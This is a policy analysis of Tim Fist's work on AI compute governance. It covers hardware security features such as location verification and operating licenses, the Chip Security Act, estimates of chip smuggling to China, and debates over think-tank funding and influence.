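# Tim Fist's Compute Governance Work: Influence and Criticism

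## Who Tim Fist is and how his ideas reach Washington

Tim Fist is an engineer turned policy researcher who studies how governments can use AI hardware to shape what people do with AI. He is director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank focused on science and innovation, and an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense and foreign policy think tank. Since 2023, his proposals have aimed to keep the best AI chips away from China and to get more of them running in the United States.

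Fist came to compute governance from industry. He spent four years as a machine-learning engineer, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Tim Fist*, a profile of him as a research affiliate. He was also head of product at Eliiza, a machine-learning consultancy, according to MATS's *Timothy Fist*, a mentor's biography from an AI safety training program. He then led strategy at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company, before moving to CNAS. SEMI's *Tim F* (2023), a speaker note from the chip industry's trade association, lists his subject as the governance of AI through computing hardware. The earliest publication listed in IFP's *Tim Fist* is from June 2024, and IFP's *Emerging Technology* still listed him as director in August 2026. He is also a doctoral candidate in engineering at Oxford, where he works on the security of AI chips, according to ITIF's *Tim Fist*, a speaker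 page of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation.

### Why chips

An AI chip is a processor that performs in parallel the enormous number of simple calculations a neural network requires. Most descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), and the developer of a leading model needs thousands of them, linked in a data center. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

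The American government already uses export controls to restrict who may have these chips. These rules forbid the sale of listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them. Compute governance is the broader idea of governing AI by controlling chips and data centers, or simply by knowing who has them. Export controls are one form of it. Other forms would include a rule that cloud companies must report very large training runs and a subsidy that gives university researchers computing time.

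*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for starting with hardware. Fist is not among its nineteen authors. The paper begins with three technical inputs to AI development: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who obtains a dataset, a piece of code or a trained model can easily copy it and send it abroad while keeping a copy. A chip is a physical object, so two buyers cannot both have it, and a government can stop its shipment.

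Sastry and colleagues break this advantage into four properties. Large-scale AI work is detectable, because thousands of chips in one place use a lot of electricity. Access is excludable, in the sense just described. Compute is quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and the operations they perform, but has no comparable unit for the ingenuity of an algorithm. The supply chain is concentrated, because a few firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the production of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Concentration probably matters most in practice, because rules that bind a few firms can reach nearly every advanced chip in the world.

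Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of compute governance. Some dangerous systems, such as narrow models for military use, need little compute. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a threshold that covers this year's strongest models may later miss equally capable ones. Controls give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or develop their own. A government that monitors computing work may also expose private and commercial information, or gain too much power over who may build AI. Sastry and colleagues would therefore limit such rules to industrial-scale computing and periodically review which technologies they cover. Their concerns about feasibility and privacy recur in objections to Fist's own proposals.

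### Four groups of proposals, several authors

Fist's proposals fall into four groups. He has argued for security features on chips, such as location verification, which lets an owner prove roughly where a chip is, or an operating license, a digital key that must be renewed to keep the chip working. He has called for tougher action against diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to buyers or countries that aren't allowed to have them, and has helped estimate how many chips reach China that way. He would limit the chips China can buy openly and the computing power Chinese companies can rent. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires cloud providers to identify their customers, would help enforce the rental limit. He has also argued, in the IFP series *Compute in America*, for making it faster to build gigawatt-scale data centers in the United States.

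Fist co-wrote most of this work. He wrote *Secure, Governable Chips*, the 2024 CNAS report on chip security, with Onni Aarne and Caleb Withers, and collaborated with Erich Grunewald on smuggling and Lennart Heim on cloud computing. Heim is also the second-named author of the nineteen-author paper, whose illustrative options include an international chip registry, reports from cloud providers on training runs, and remote enforcement through hardware.

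The idea that compute matters greatly for AI governance is older than any of these papers. Sastry and colleagues name Tim Hwang, who wrote about it in 2018, as among the first to point it out. IFP's *Team* lists Hwang, Fist's colleague there, as a senior technology fellow and Miles Brundage, one of Sastry's co-authors, as a non-resident senior fellow. A congressional aide who likes the idea of chips that can prove their location could have come across it in several places, from people who work with one another.

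### How to tell influence from coincidence

IFP describes its aim as "counterfactual policy impact", meaning a change that would not have happened without its work. This is the right test, but it is very hard to apply because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without IFP. The public record instead contains evidence of three different strengths.

The best evidence of Fist's influence is a policymaker naming him or citing one of his papers in a bill, a hearing or an official document. This shows that his work reached the policymaker, who may still have used it only to support a decision already made.

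A bill or order that repeats a distinctive detail of his work without mentioning him is weaker evidence of his influence. Many people have advocated the general idea that chips should verify their location, so finding it in a bill tells us little about Fist's influence. A particular method, deadline or number that rival proposals lack would tell us more, although he and the drafters might still have taken it from the same third person.

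The weakest evidence of influence is that a policy came after his paper. Think tanks publish when a decision is pending, so their papers tend to appear shortly before decisions whether or not anyone in government reads them. In March 2025, for example, IFP published twelve recommendations for the AI Action Plan that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was preparing. Many others also sent in recommendations, and IFP published an analysis of them the following month. If the plan later included something IFP had asked for, the timing alone would not show whether IFP or someone else had influenced it.

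Fist has had a good deal of access to policymakers, though that doesn't show they took his advice. He testified to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology in April 2025 on what the United States should learn from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. ITIF lists him for a July 2025 event on location mandates for chips. IFP staff brief congressional offices and give federal agencies technical help. However, the Defense Department announced in 2026 that it would limit its institutional ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile from a conservative watchdog.

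### The money behind the think tanks

Some critics would start with who pays for the research. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in 2023, investigated Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Politico traced its money to think tanks, including RAND, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and CNAS, and to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow in their office.

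In the article, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought that licensing advanced AI would entrench a few leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had financial ties to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to the arrangement itself, because he thought congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has any policy interest.

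Raji's complaint does not fit Fist's work well. He writes more about chips, China and electricity than about licenses for models. The company with the most to lose from controls on chip sales is Nvidia, which is the dominant supplier of AI chips, not a small challenger. Stretton's concern about funders does not depend on the policy's content. Fist is a think-tank researcher, not a congressional fellow, but the same funder has supported both of his institutions.

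Open Philanthropy's grants to IFP are large relative to IFP's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* (2021) gives the first as $2,215,000, and its *Institute for Progress General Support (2023)* (2023) adds three more totaling $9,341,660 over three years, or about $3.1 million a year if spread evenly. IFP spent $3.1 million in 2023 and $3.6 million in 2024, according to the tax-filing figures in Grantable's *Institute for Progress*, so Open Philanthropy could have covered most of the budget. It made the grants under its innovation policy program, whose stated subjects include immigration and scientific research, rather than its program on AI risk. But IFP says that the vast majority of its support is unrestricted, so the money could still have paid for work on chips, and an outsider cannot tell how much of it did.

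Open Philanthropy's funding for CNAS is explicitly for AI work and makes up a smaller share of revenue. Open Philanthropy recommended $5,149,398 over three years for work on AI policy and governance, under its AI risk program. That is roughly $1.7 million a year, or about an eighth of CNAS's 2024 revenue, which InfluenceWatch puts at $14.1 million. Open Philanthropy also reports giving $116,744 for CNAS researcher Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security, and its *Center for a New American Security Risks from Militarized AI* lists $101,187 for a working group on military AI.

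The same funder supports much of the surrounding field. Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.4 million for a technical program at the Oxford initiative where Fist is an affiliate, though the notice doesn't connect him with the money. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records another $11.5 million for a think tank that also works on compute governance. Because of this shared funding, agreement among several of these institutions is somewhat weaker evidence for an idea than agreement among the same number of institutions with unrelated funders, though the grants don't show that a donor dictated any finding.

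The recipients deny that the money buys conclusions. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a CNAS spokesperson said that the think tank takes no institutional positions and accepts funds from a broad range of sources. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said that many grantees do not share its concerns about catastrophe, and rejected the suggestion of a financial motive. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. But in an August 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy wrote that the program would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also professed to value ideological diversity.

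IFP's answer is that it takes no donations from corporations or foreign governments. This rule is valuable for research on chips, since chipmakers and cloud companies have billions of dollars at stake in the conclusions. But it doesn't address critics who worry about a foundation's influence. IFP openly lists Open Philanthropy among its supporters, along with the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures and the Smith Richardson Foundation. It has also listed Matt Clancy of Open Philanthropy as a non-resident senior fellow.

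By the autumn of 2025 the criticism had reached export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed to one Horizon fellow who had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who had researched them at BIS. It also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for top chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The Banks example rests only on timing, which is weak evidence for an accusation, just as it is for a claim of success. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work.

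### Pressure from the other side

Nvidia attacked the bill in similar terms. In October 2025, the New York Times report *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* described a lobbying campaign that portrayed the new rules as the product of "A.I. doomers". The newspaper reported that the company could make up to $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's known grants to IFP and CNAS total about $17 million over several years.

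Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has reported that this imbalance creates "widespread fear" among think-tank researchers who publish against Nvidia's interests. He collected scattered public accounts and spoke with a range of people, which was enough to make a case that the fear exists and affects the debate. He had heard rumors of attempted firings and hostile press stories but had no direct proof that Nvidia had done anything wrong, and he left open whether the fear was justified. If he is right, some researchers have kept quiet about chip controls, and their number can't be determined from published work. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes Adler's report but adds no testimony of its own, and it takes its figures on chip exports from IFP.

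In March 2026, Transformer's *Not everyone's happy about Jensen Huang's direct line to Trump* provided somewhat more independent support. Five sources described Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as heavy-handed, and most asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. However, they came from President Trump's circle, not from think tanks. Nvidia did not respond to Transformer's questions.

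## Security features on chips and the Chip Security Act

In the spring of 2025, Nvidia's public position was that it could not track its chips after selling them, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). BIS could not track them either. Exporters check buyers against an official blacklist, but a smuggler can evade it by setting up a new shell company, which costs a few thousand dollars and takes a few days at most. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a primer that Fist wrote with Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, recounts how a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Fist proposes building part of the enforcement into the chips themselves.

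### A chip that checks itself

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) sets out the full design. It starts with a security module, a small dedicated processor that chipmakers would build into every high-performance data center chip. The module would check the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, and block the chip if the firmware was not genuine and up to date. Owners would therefore have to install security fixes to keep their chips working.

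Trustworthy firmware makes remote attestation possible. The chip produces a signed statement about itself, such as which software it is running or how much computation it has put into a training run, and an outsider can verify it. A sealed-off part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, protects the statement from forgery. A regulator could then confirm the size of a training run without seeing the developer's code or data.

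The operating license adds enforcement, because the module requires a current key from the manufacturer or a regulator. They would not issue a new key to an owner who acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement or who refuses a legally required check.

Many of these parts already exist. iPhones use similar hardware to block unauthorized applications, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Commercial chips lack protection against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. According to the CNAS primer, Nvidia described "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope for the security features of its H100 chip.

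How much protection a chip needs depends on who is attacking it. Fist, Aarne and Withers distinguish three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very afraid of discovery. In a covert setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to hide their actions. In an open setting, they spend very heavily and don't care who finds out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of a workshop with hardware security researchers, uses the same three categories and adds that the military and commercial rewards for cheating may require unusually reliable defenses.

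Tamper evidence, a permanent mark left by any interference, would deter covert attackers as long as inspectors sometimes check the chips. It would do little against a military that holds smuggled chips and will never admit an inspector, so in that case the chip itself has to resist attack. Fist and his co-authors estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to 4 years of work. They suggested that in the meantime chipmakers could use firmware updates to put an early version of the license on chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion.

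They also wanted to give chipmakers a reason to do this work. Under what they called "advance export market commitments", the Commerce Department would promise easier exports to firms that built specified security features. It might agree not to extend controls to new countries, or relax its presumption against licenses for lower-risk customers in China. They modeled this on the advance market commitment for vaccines, in which a government guarantees a market for a product that doesn't exist yet. Eleven months later, the primer proposed a similar incentive. Exports to the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, for example, would keep the presumption of approval if the chips had secure location verification, and would otherwise face a presumption of denial.

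### Locating a chip by the delay

Location verification is a much simpler feature. The primer's method comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a May 2024 study by Asher Brass and Aarne at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Trusted "landmark" servers around the world send a chip a short message, or ping. The chip signs the message with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time.

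Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the ping was sent, the signal traveled at most 2,000 km out and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. In general, the maximum distance is the signal's speed multiplied by half the round-trip time. A cautious regulator might use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, in case part of the link ran by radio, which would widen the radius to 1,500 km.

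An owner can make a chip look farther from the server than it is, by holding back the reply or routing it through distant computers, but can't remove the delay that distance causes. To make a chip in China look close to a server in Australia, a smuggler would have to extract its secret key and give it to a machine near the server that could sign in the chip's place. Even this simple location check therefore needs some hardware security to protect the key.

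The result is coarse because ordinary delays have the same effect as deliberate ones. Cables take detours, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign its reply, so the calculated maximum is always larger than the true distance. That matters little in the primer's example, where a server in Australia checks chips sold to Indonesia, which lies between Australia and China. If the nearest Chinese territory is 4,000 km from the server, any reply within 40 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in China. It is much harder to show this for a chip in Hanoi, roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, because the check would need a nearby server and a reply within a millisecond or two.

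A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is in China, since the chip may have a bad connection. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS would be more precise, but that attackers can fake its signals and data center walls often block them.

In a check of this kind, the server records a distance and a person decides whether to investigate. The check doesn't disable the chip, whereas an operating license can. An endnote in the primer describes a way to combine the two, in which the chip itself sends the ping, measures the delay, and slows down if it can't prove that it is outside a restricted region. Fist and his co-authors warn that this version would need far stronger protection against tampering.

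### From think-tank papers to the defense bill

The government was interested in secure chips before Fist's report came out. When BIS tightened its controls in October 2023, it asked for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of dangerous models, and said that chips with these features could become exempt from the controls. *Secure, Governable Chips* cites this request. RAND published a paper on the same subject ten days after CNAS published Fist's. Fist and his co-authors were helping to answer the Commerce Department's request, so they can't take sole credit for the idea of trading security features for market access.

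The first sign of interest in Congress is slightly better evidence of their influence. In July 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee told the department to report on the feasibility of "on-chip mechanisms for export control". The CNAS report's subtitle uses the phrase "on-chip mechanisms", whereas RAND wrote of "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms". But the phrase is fairly obvious, and a committee aide could have picked it up elsewhere.

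The December 2024 primer advised policymakers to concentrate on features they could use immediately, such as country-level location verification, and to fund research on the rest. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Reuters he was planning a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from booting up. Reuters quoted Fist as saying that the tracking would give only a general, country-level location, but that BIS could then separate chips "very likely to not have been smuggled" from those that deserved investigation.

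The quotation shows that a reporter regarded Fist as an authority, but not whether Foster did. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, so he may not have needed a think tank to explain the physics. Others were also promoting the idea. AI Frontiers notes that a 2025 report co-written by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued for a similar approach.

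Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight introduced it in the House on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would have required exporters to fit advanced AI chips with location-verification technology. It would also have required them to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that agencies explore location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. Congress had been considering the bill for two months by then, so IFP's submission was only one of several possible sources of the idea.

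The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) counts about four kinds of qualifying mechanism, including pings and periodic on-site audits. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, the text also rules out any reading that would require a feature that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

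The committee's text therefore contains only the least distinctive part of Fist's program. It allows for the country-level check he recommended, which many others also supported. It requires no operating license, and its geofencing clause seems to also exclude the self-slowing chip in the primer's endnote. Its central provision imposes an obligation on exporters, whereas Fist and his co-authors had wanted to offer them something in return. He probably helped to make location checks familiar and respectable in Washington, but a drafter could have found every idea the provisions share with his work in that of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Schmidt or Foster.

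The bill's best chance of becoming law is inclusion in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In November 2026 negotiators were considering adding it and two other chip bills to the package. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

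*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed. Scott had agreed to attach three bills, led by the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of the best chips to China. The Chip Security Act is presumably one of the other two. Congressional leaders had not released the final text as of December 4, though Bloomberg expected it within days. Until it is released, nobody outside the talks can be sure which version of the Chip Security Act it includes.

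### Whether the checks would work

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member of the association, but Foster, a sponsor of the bill, recalls the private reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the MIT Technology Review interview in which he said this. His account is not strong evidence, because it rests on his memory of a private conversation. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

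Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers, is better evidence. The company announced it in December 2025. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said customers could use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

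After this, it is hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. But Fleet Intelligence doesn't prove that they work against an owner who is trying to cheat, and a customer who cooperates with a compliance tool is probably not a smuggler. Smuggling is also a large problem. Fist helped produce an estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

The bill has supporters well outside Fist's circle. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) endorsed ping-based checks and noted that developers had demonstrated them on Nvidia's H100. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter for the bill, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. These firms know the subject, but they may also hope to gain business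 from a tracking mandate.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company, or it could be in a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is correct, and no ping can reveal who is renting a chip. The article also argues that owners could route pings through proxy networks or disable them. The proxy argument is weaker, because a detour only adds delay. Owners could switch the software off, but a chip that stops responding becomes a candidate for inspection.

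The most careful assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They concluded that location checks would produce leads for investigators and impose costs on smugglers, but had "significant shortcomings" that had received too little attention. They preferred pings to the other remote methods, with physical inspections to follow up leads, and called the cost feasible but "non-trivial". Brass and Aarne had been more optimistic, estimating that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

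Even a few leads would help BIS, whose resources are "extremely constrained", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. CSET's findings support Fist's limited claim to Reuters that location checks would show BIS where to look, but not the expectation that the checks would end smuggling.

### Back doors and kill switches

Nvidia's public case against chip controls has been mainly about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips have no back doors or kill switches and should not have them, because any built-in way to take control of a chip is also a target for hackers. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a back door for government officials. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri use the same chip as their example of a bad design. Like Nvidia, they think secret access is dangerous,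 but they disagree with the company about whether a security feature has to involve it.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to worry. A few days before Reber's post, China's cyber regulator questioned the company about its H20 chip (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could "remotely shut down the technology". Whether or not the accusation had any basis, a foreign government was already using the idea of trackable American chips against Nvidia, so proposals like Fist's can harm chip companies before anyone adopts them.

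Supporters of the bill have a good reply to the objection that location checks are a back door. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a back door is hidden access, whereas a chip's owner would know about the ping software and control it, and that the software would run over channels Nvidia already uses to manage chips. Data centers that are cut off from the internet could submit to audits instead. The group also says that pings can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, which is considerably more precise than the country-level location Fist described. That precision would require a reply in less than a millisecond, so a landmark server would have to be very near the chip. Owners who worry about privacy would have reason to prefer fewer servers and a less precise location, which would still be enough to rule out China in most places.

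The reply is much less convincing for operating licenses. Fist and his co-authors say they don't advocate a switch that lets someone turn off a chip at will. In the primer's version, called offline licensing, a license lasts for a set time or amount of computation, and the chip slows down or stops when the license runs out. Issuing a new license could require several parties to agree, including companies and governments. These safeguards would prevent a sudden shutdown and make it harder for one official to abuse the system, but the owner would still need someone else's permission to keep using its own machine.

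struct (2024), a technology blogger, compared the CNAS and RAND designs to digital rights management, the software locks that media companies use to control what people do with films and music they have paid for. The comparison is fair as far as licenses go. Licenses also give practical form to Sastry and colleagues' worry about government power. A government that could refuse to renew licenses for smugglers could also refuse a company it disliked. A foreign buyer who distrusts Washington has good reason to care about this, even if the license contains no back door at all.

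### Complaints that the bill is too weak

Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, makes the opposite criticism. The committee's text accepts "periodic" audits, so an exporter could comply through inspections the owner expects, and a smuggler with notice can move chips in or out before the auditors arrive. The Malaysian case shows that inspectors can examine chips that are about to leave for China. Rehman also objects that the deadlines are longer than in the May 2025 version, and suspects that industry pressure is the reason.

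The CSET paper nonetheless proposes starting with a flexible rule, much like the committee's. Companies would try different methods, and BIS could later make the best one compulsory. The paper also addresses a different gap, since responsibility for a chip can get lost when it changes hands. It proposes that one body, whether BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party, always know where each chip belongs and check that it is there. The one-year deadline is only a maximum, so the Commerce Department could act sooner.

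Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced GPUs would need a license to operate and a chip could not connect until someone had verified it, as Newsroom America reports. This would revive the half of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out, and it is close to the operating license in *Secure, Governable Chips*. The objection about kill switches misreads the Chip Security Act, but it would apply to the stricter bill. Even if that bill closely matched the primer's metered license, it would be hard to trace to Fist, since he and his co-authors credit that design to researchers at RAND and to James Petrie, who published a firmware version of it in 2024.

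## Smuggling, chip sales and cloud access for China

Chinese developers get American computing power by buying smuggled chips, buying the chips that the US government lets Nvidia sell them, and renting chips in data centers outside China. In June 2023, Fist co-wrote *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* for Foreign Policy. The article cited reports that blacklisted Chinese entities, including the country's top nuclear weapons lab, were getting restricted chips through both smuggling and cloud rental.

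### How many chips smugglers move

Fist and Erich Grunewald published their first estimate in October 2023, in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*. They guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or perhaps the low thousands. They thought a concerted effort could raise this to thousands or tens of thousands a year, and gave even odds that the number would exceed 12,500 in 2024. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, put the median for 2024 at about 140,000, eleven times the earlier figure of 12,500.

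The 2025 figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which combines several uncertain estimates. The modeler gives each unknown quantity a range of possible values. A computer draws a random value from each range, calculates a total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the figure is.

Grunewald and Fist modeled two smuggling routes. On the first, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries, and the yearly total is the number of vendors in China multiplied by what each one sells. Drawing on press investigations, they assumed that 38 to 150 vendors each sell 17 to 1,000 chips a month, which gives a yearly total of between fewer than 8,000 and 1.8 million chips. If 75 vendors each sold 130 chips a month, for example, the total would be 117,000. On the second route, real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips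 in bulk and send some on to China. After weighting and combining the routes, Grunewald and Fist concluded that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips.

They compared this with sellers' advertisements. They found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for individual chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who disclosed their stock averaged about 1,200 chips in the server listings and 400 in the chip listings, which implies roughly 100,000 chips in all. This is close to the model's median, but it is a weak check. Some listings are probably fake, the biggest deals are unlikely to appear online, and the listings show stock on one date rather than a year's sales. The number of vendors in the model also matches what they found in this search, so the two estimates aren't fully independent.

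Grunewald and Fist estimate from their model that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. For inference, the running of finished models, the range was 1 to 30 percent and the median 6 percent. They describe these figures as possible outcomes rather than a count of confirmed cases. However, they overstate their findings when they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, because their model makes that only more likely than not.

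Advocates repeated the estimate without its uncertainty. When the Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act, it wrote that "an estimated 140,000 advanced chips" had reached China in 2024, but gave no range or source. The researchers had considered 10,000 possible.

Later evidence suggests that the median was about right or somewhat low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. Together these had the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

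Epoch AI's findings agree with Fist's partly because half of its model uses his and Grunewald's assumptions about vendors. Epoch AI also thanks both of them for feedback. The other half of the model, which is more independent, starts with indictments and press investigations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. Isabel Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

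Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took much longer to accept that there was a problem. According to Fortune, he said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. But most known cases involved H100 chips and servers, which are much easier to move, and newspapers had been reporting on them since 2024.

On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also defended his earlier denials, saying he had believed that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company now under investigation, was not diverting chips. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), added that no company can stop smuggling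 alone. His admission supports Fist's claim that smuggling is real, but not any particular estimate of its size. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

### How to catch smugglers

In 2023 Fist and Grunewald proposed that BIS keep a registry of exported chips and inspect a random sample. If 10,000 of a million exported chips were missing, each random check would have a 99 percent chance of selecting a chip that was where it should be. The chance of finding no missing chips in 229 checks would be 0.99 to the power 229, or about 10 percent. About 460 checks a year would therefore give BIS 90 percent confidence, in any six-month period, that nobody had smuggled 10,000 chips. Fist and Grunewald estimated that a full program would cost about $11 million a year,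 and suggested that owners could mail in the selected chips.

By 2025 they thought manual inspections were too easy to fool. They made six recommendations:

- Chip companies and distributors should vet their buyers more closely.
- BIS should require a report whenever more than 100 controlled chips change owner or location abroad.
- Chip designers should add location verification.
- Intelligence agencies should help BIS find smuggling networks.
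- Congress should pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties, and let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf.
- Congress should raise BIS's budget from $191 million to the $313 million the White House had requested for 2026.

The case for giving BIS more money for export enforcement is strong. It had about $55 million for this work in 2024, and a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made $140 million in profit from three reported cases.

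Fist deserves little credit for originating the last two ideas. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a whistleblower bill in April 2025, two months before his paper, and the budget figure came from the White House. When he and Grunewald asked for another $57 million for BIS in 2023, they also took about $45 million of that figure from recommendations by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). His work more plausibly influenced the reporting requirement. Senator Mitt Romney raised a similar idea at a hearing in April 2024, six months after the registry proposal, although the timing doesn't show where he got it.

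### Chips that Nvidia may sell

Fist made his general case for limiting chip sales in April 2025, in testimony to a House subcommittee about DeepSeek. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025) disputed the view of many commentators that the Chinese company's success proved export controls had failed. He said its models were about eight months behind the best American ones and relied on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's founder had said the company's problem was the chip embargo, not funding. Fist called export controls "the main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to Chinese parity in AI. The founder's remark is much better evidence that the controls were the main obstacle than that they were perhaps the only one.

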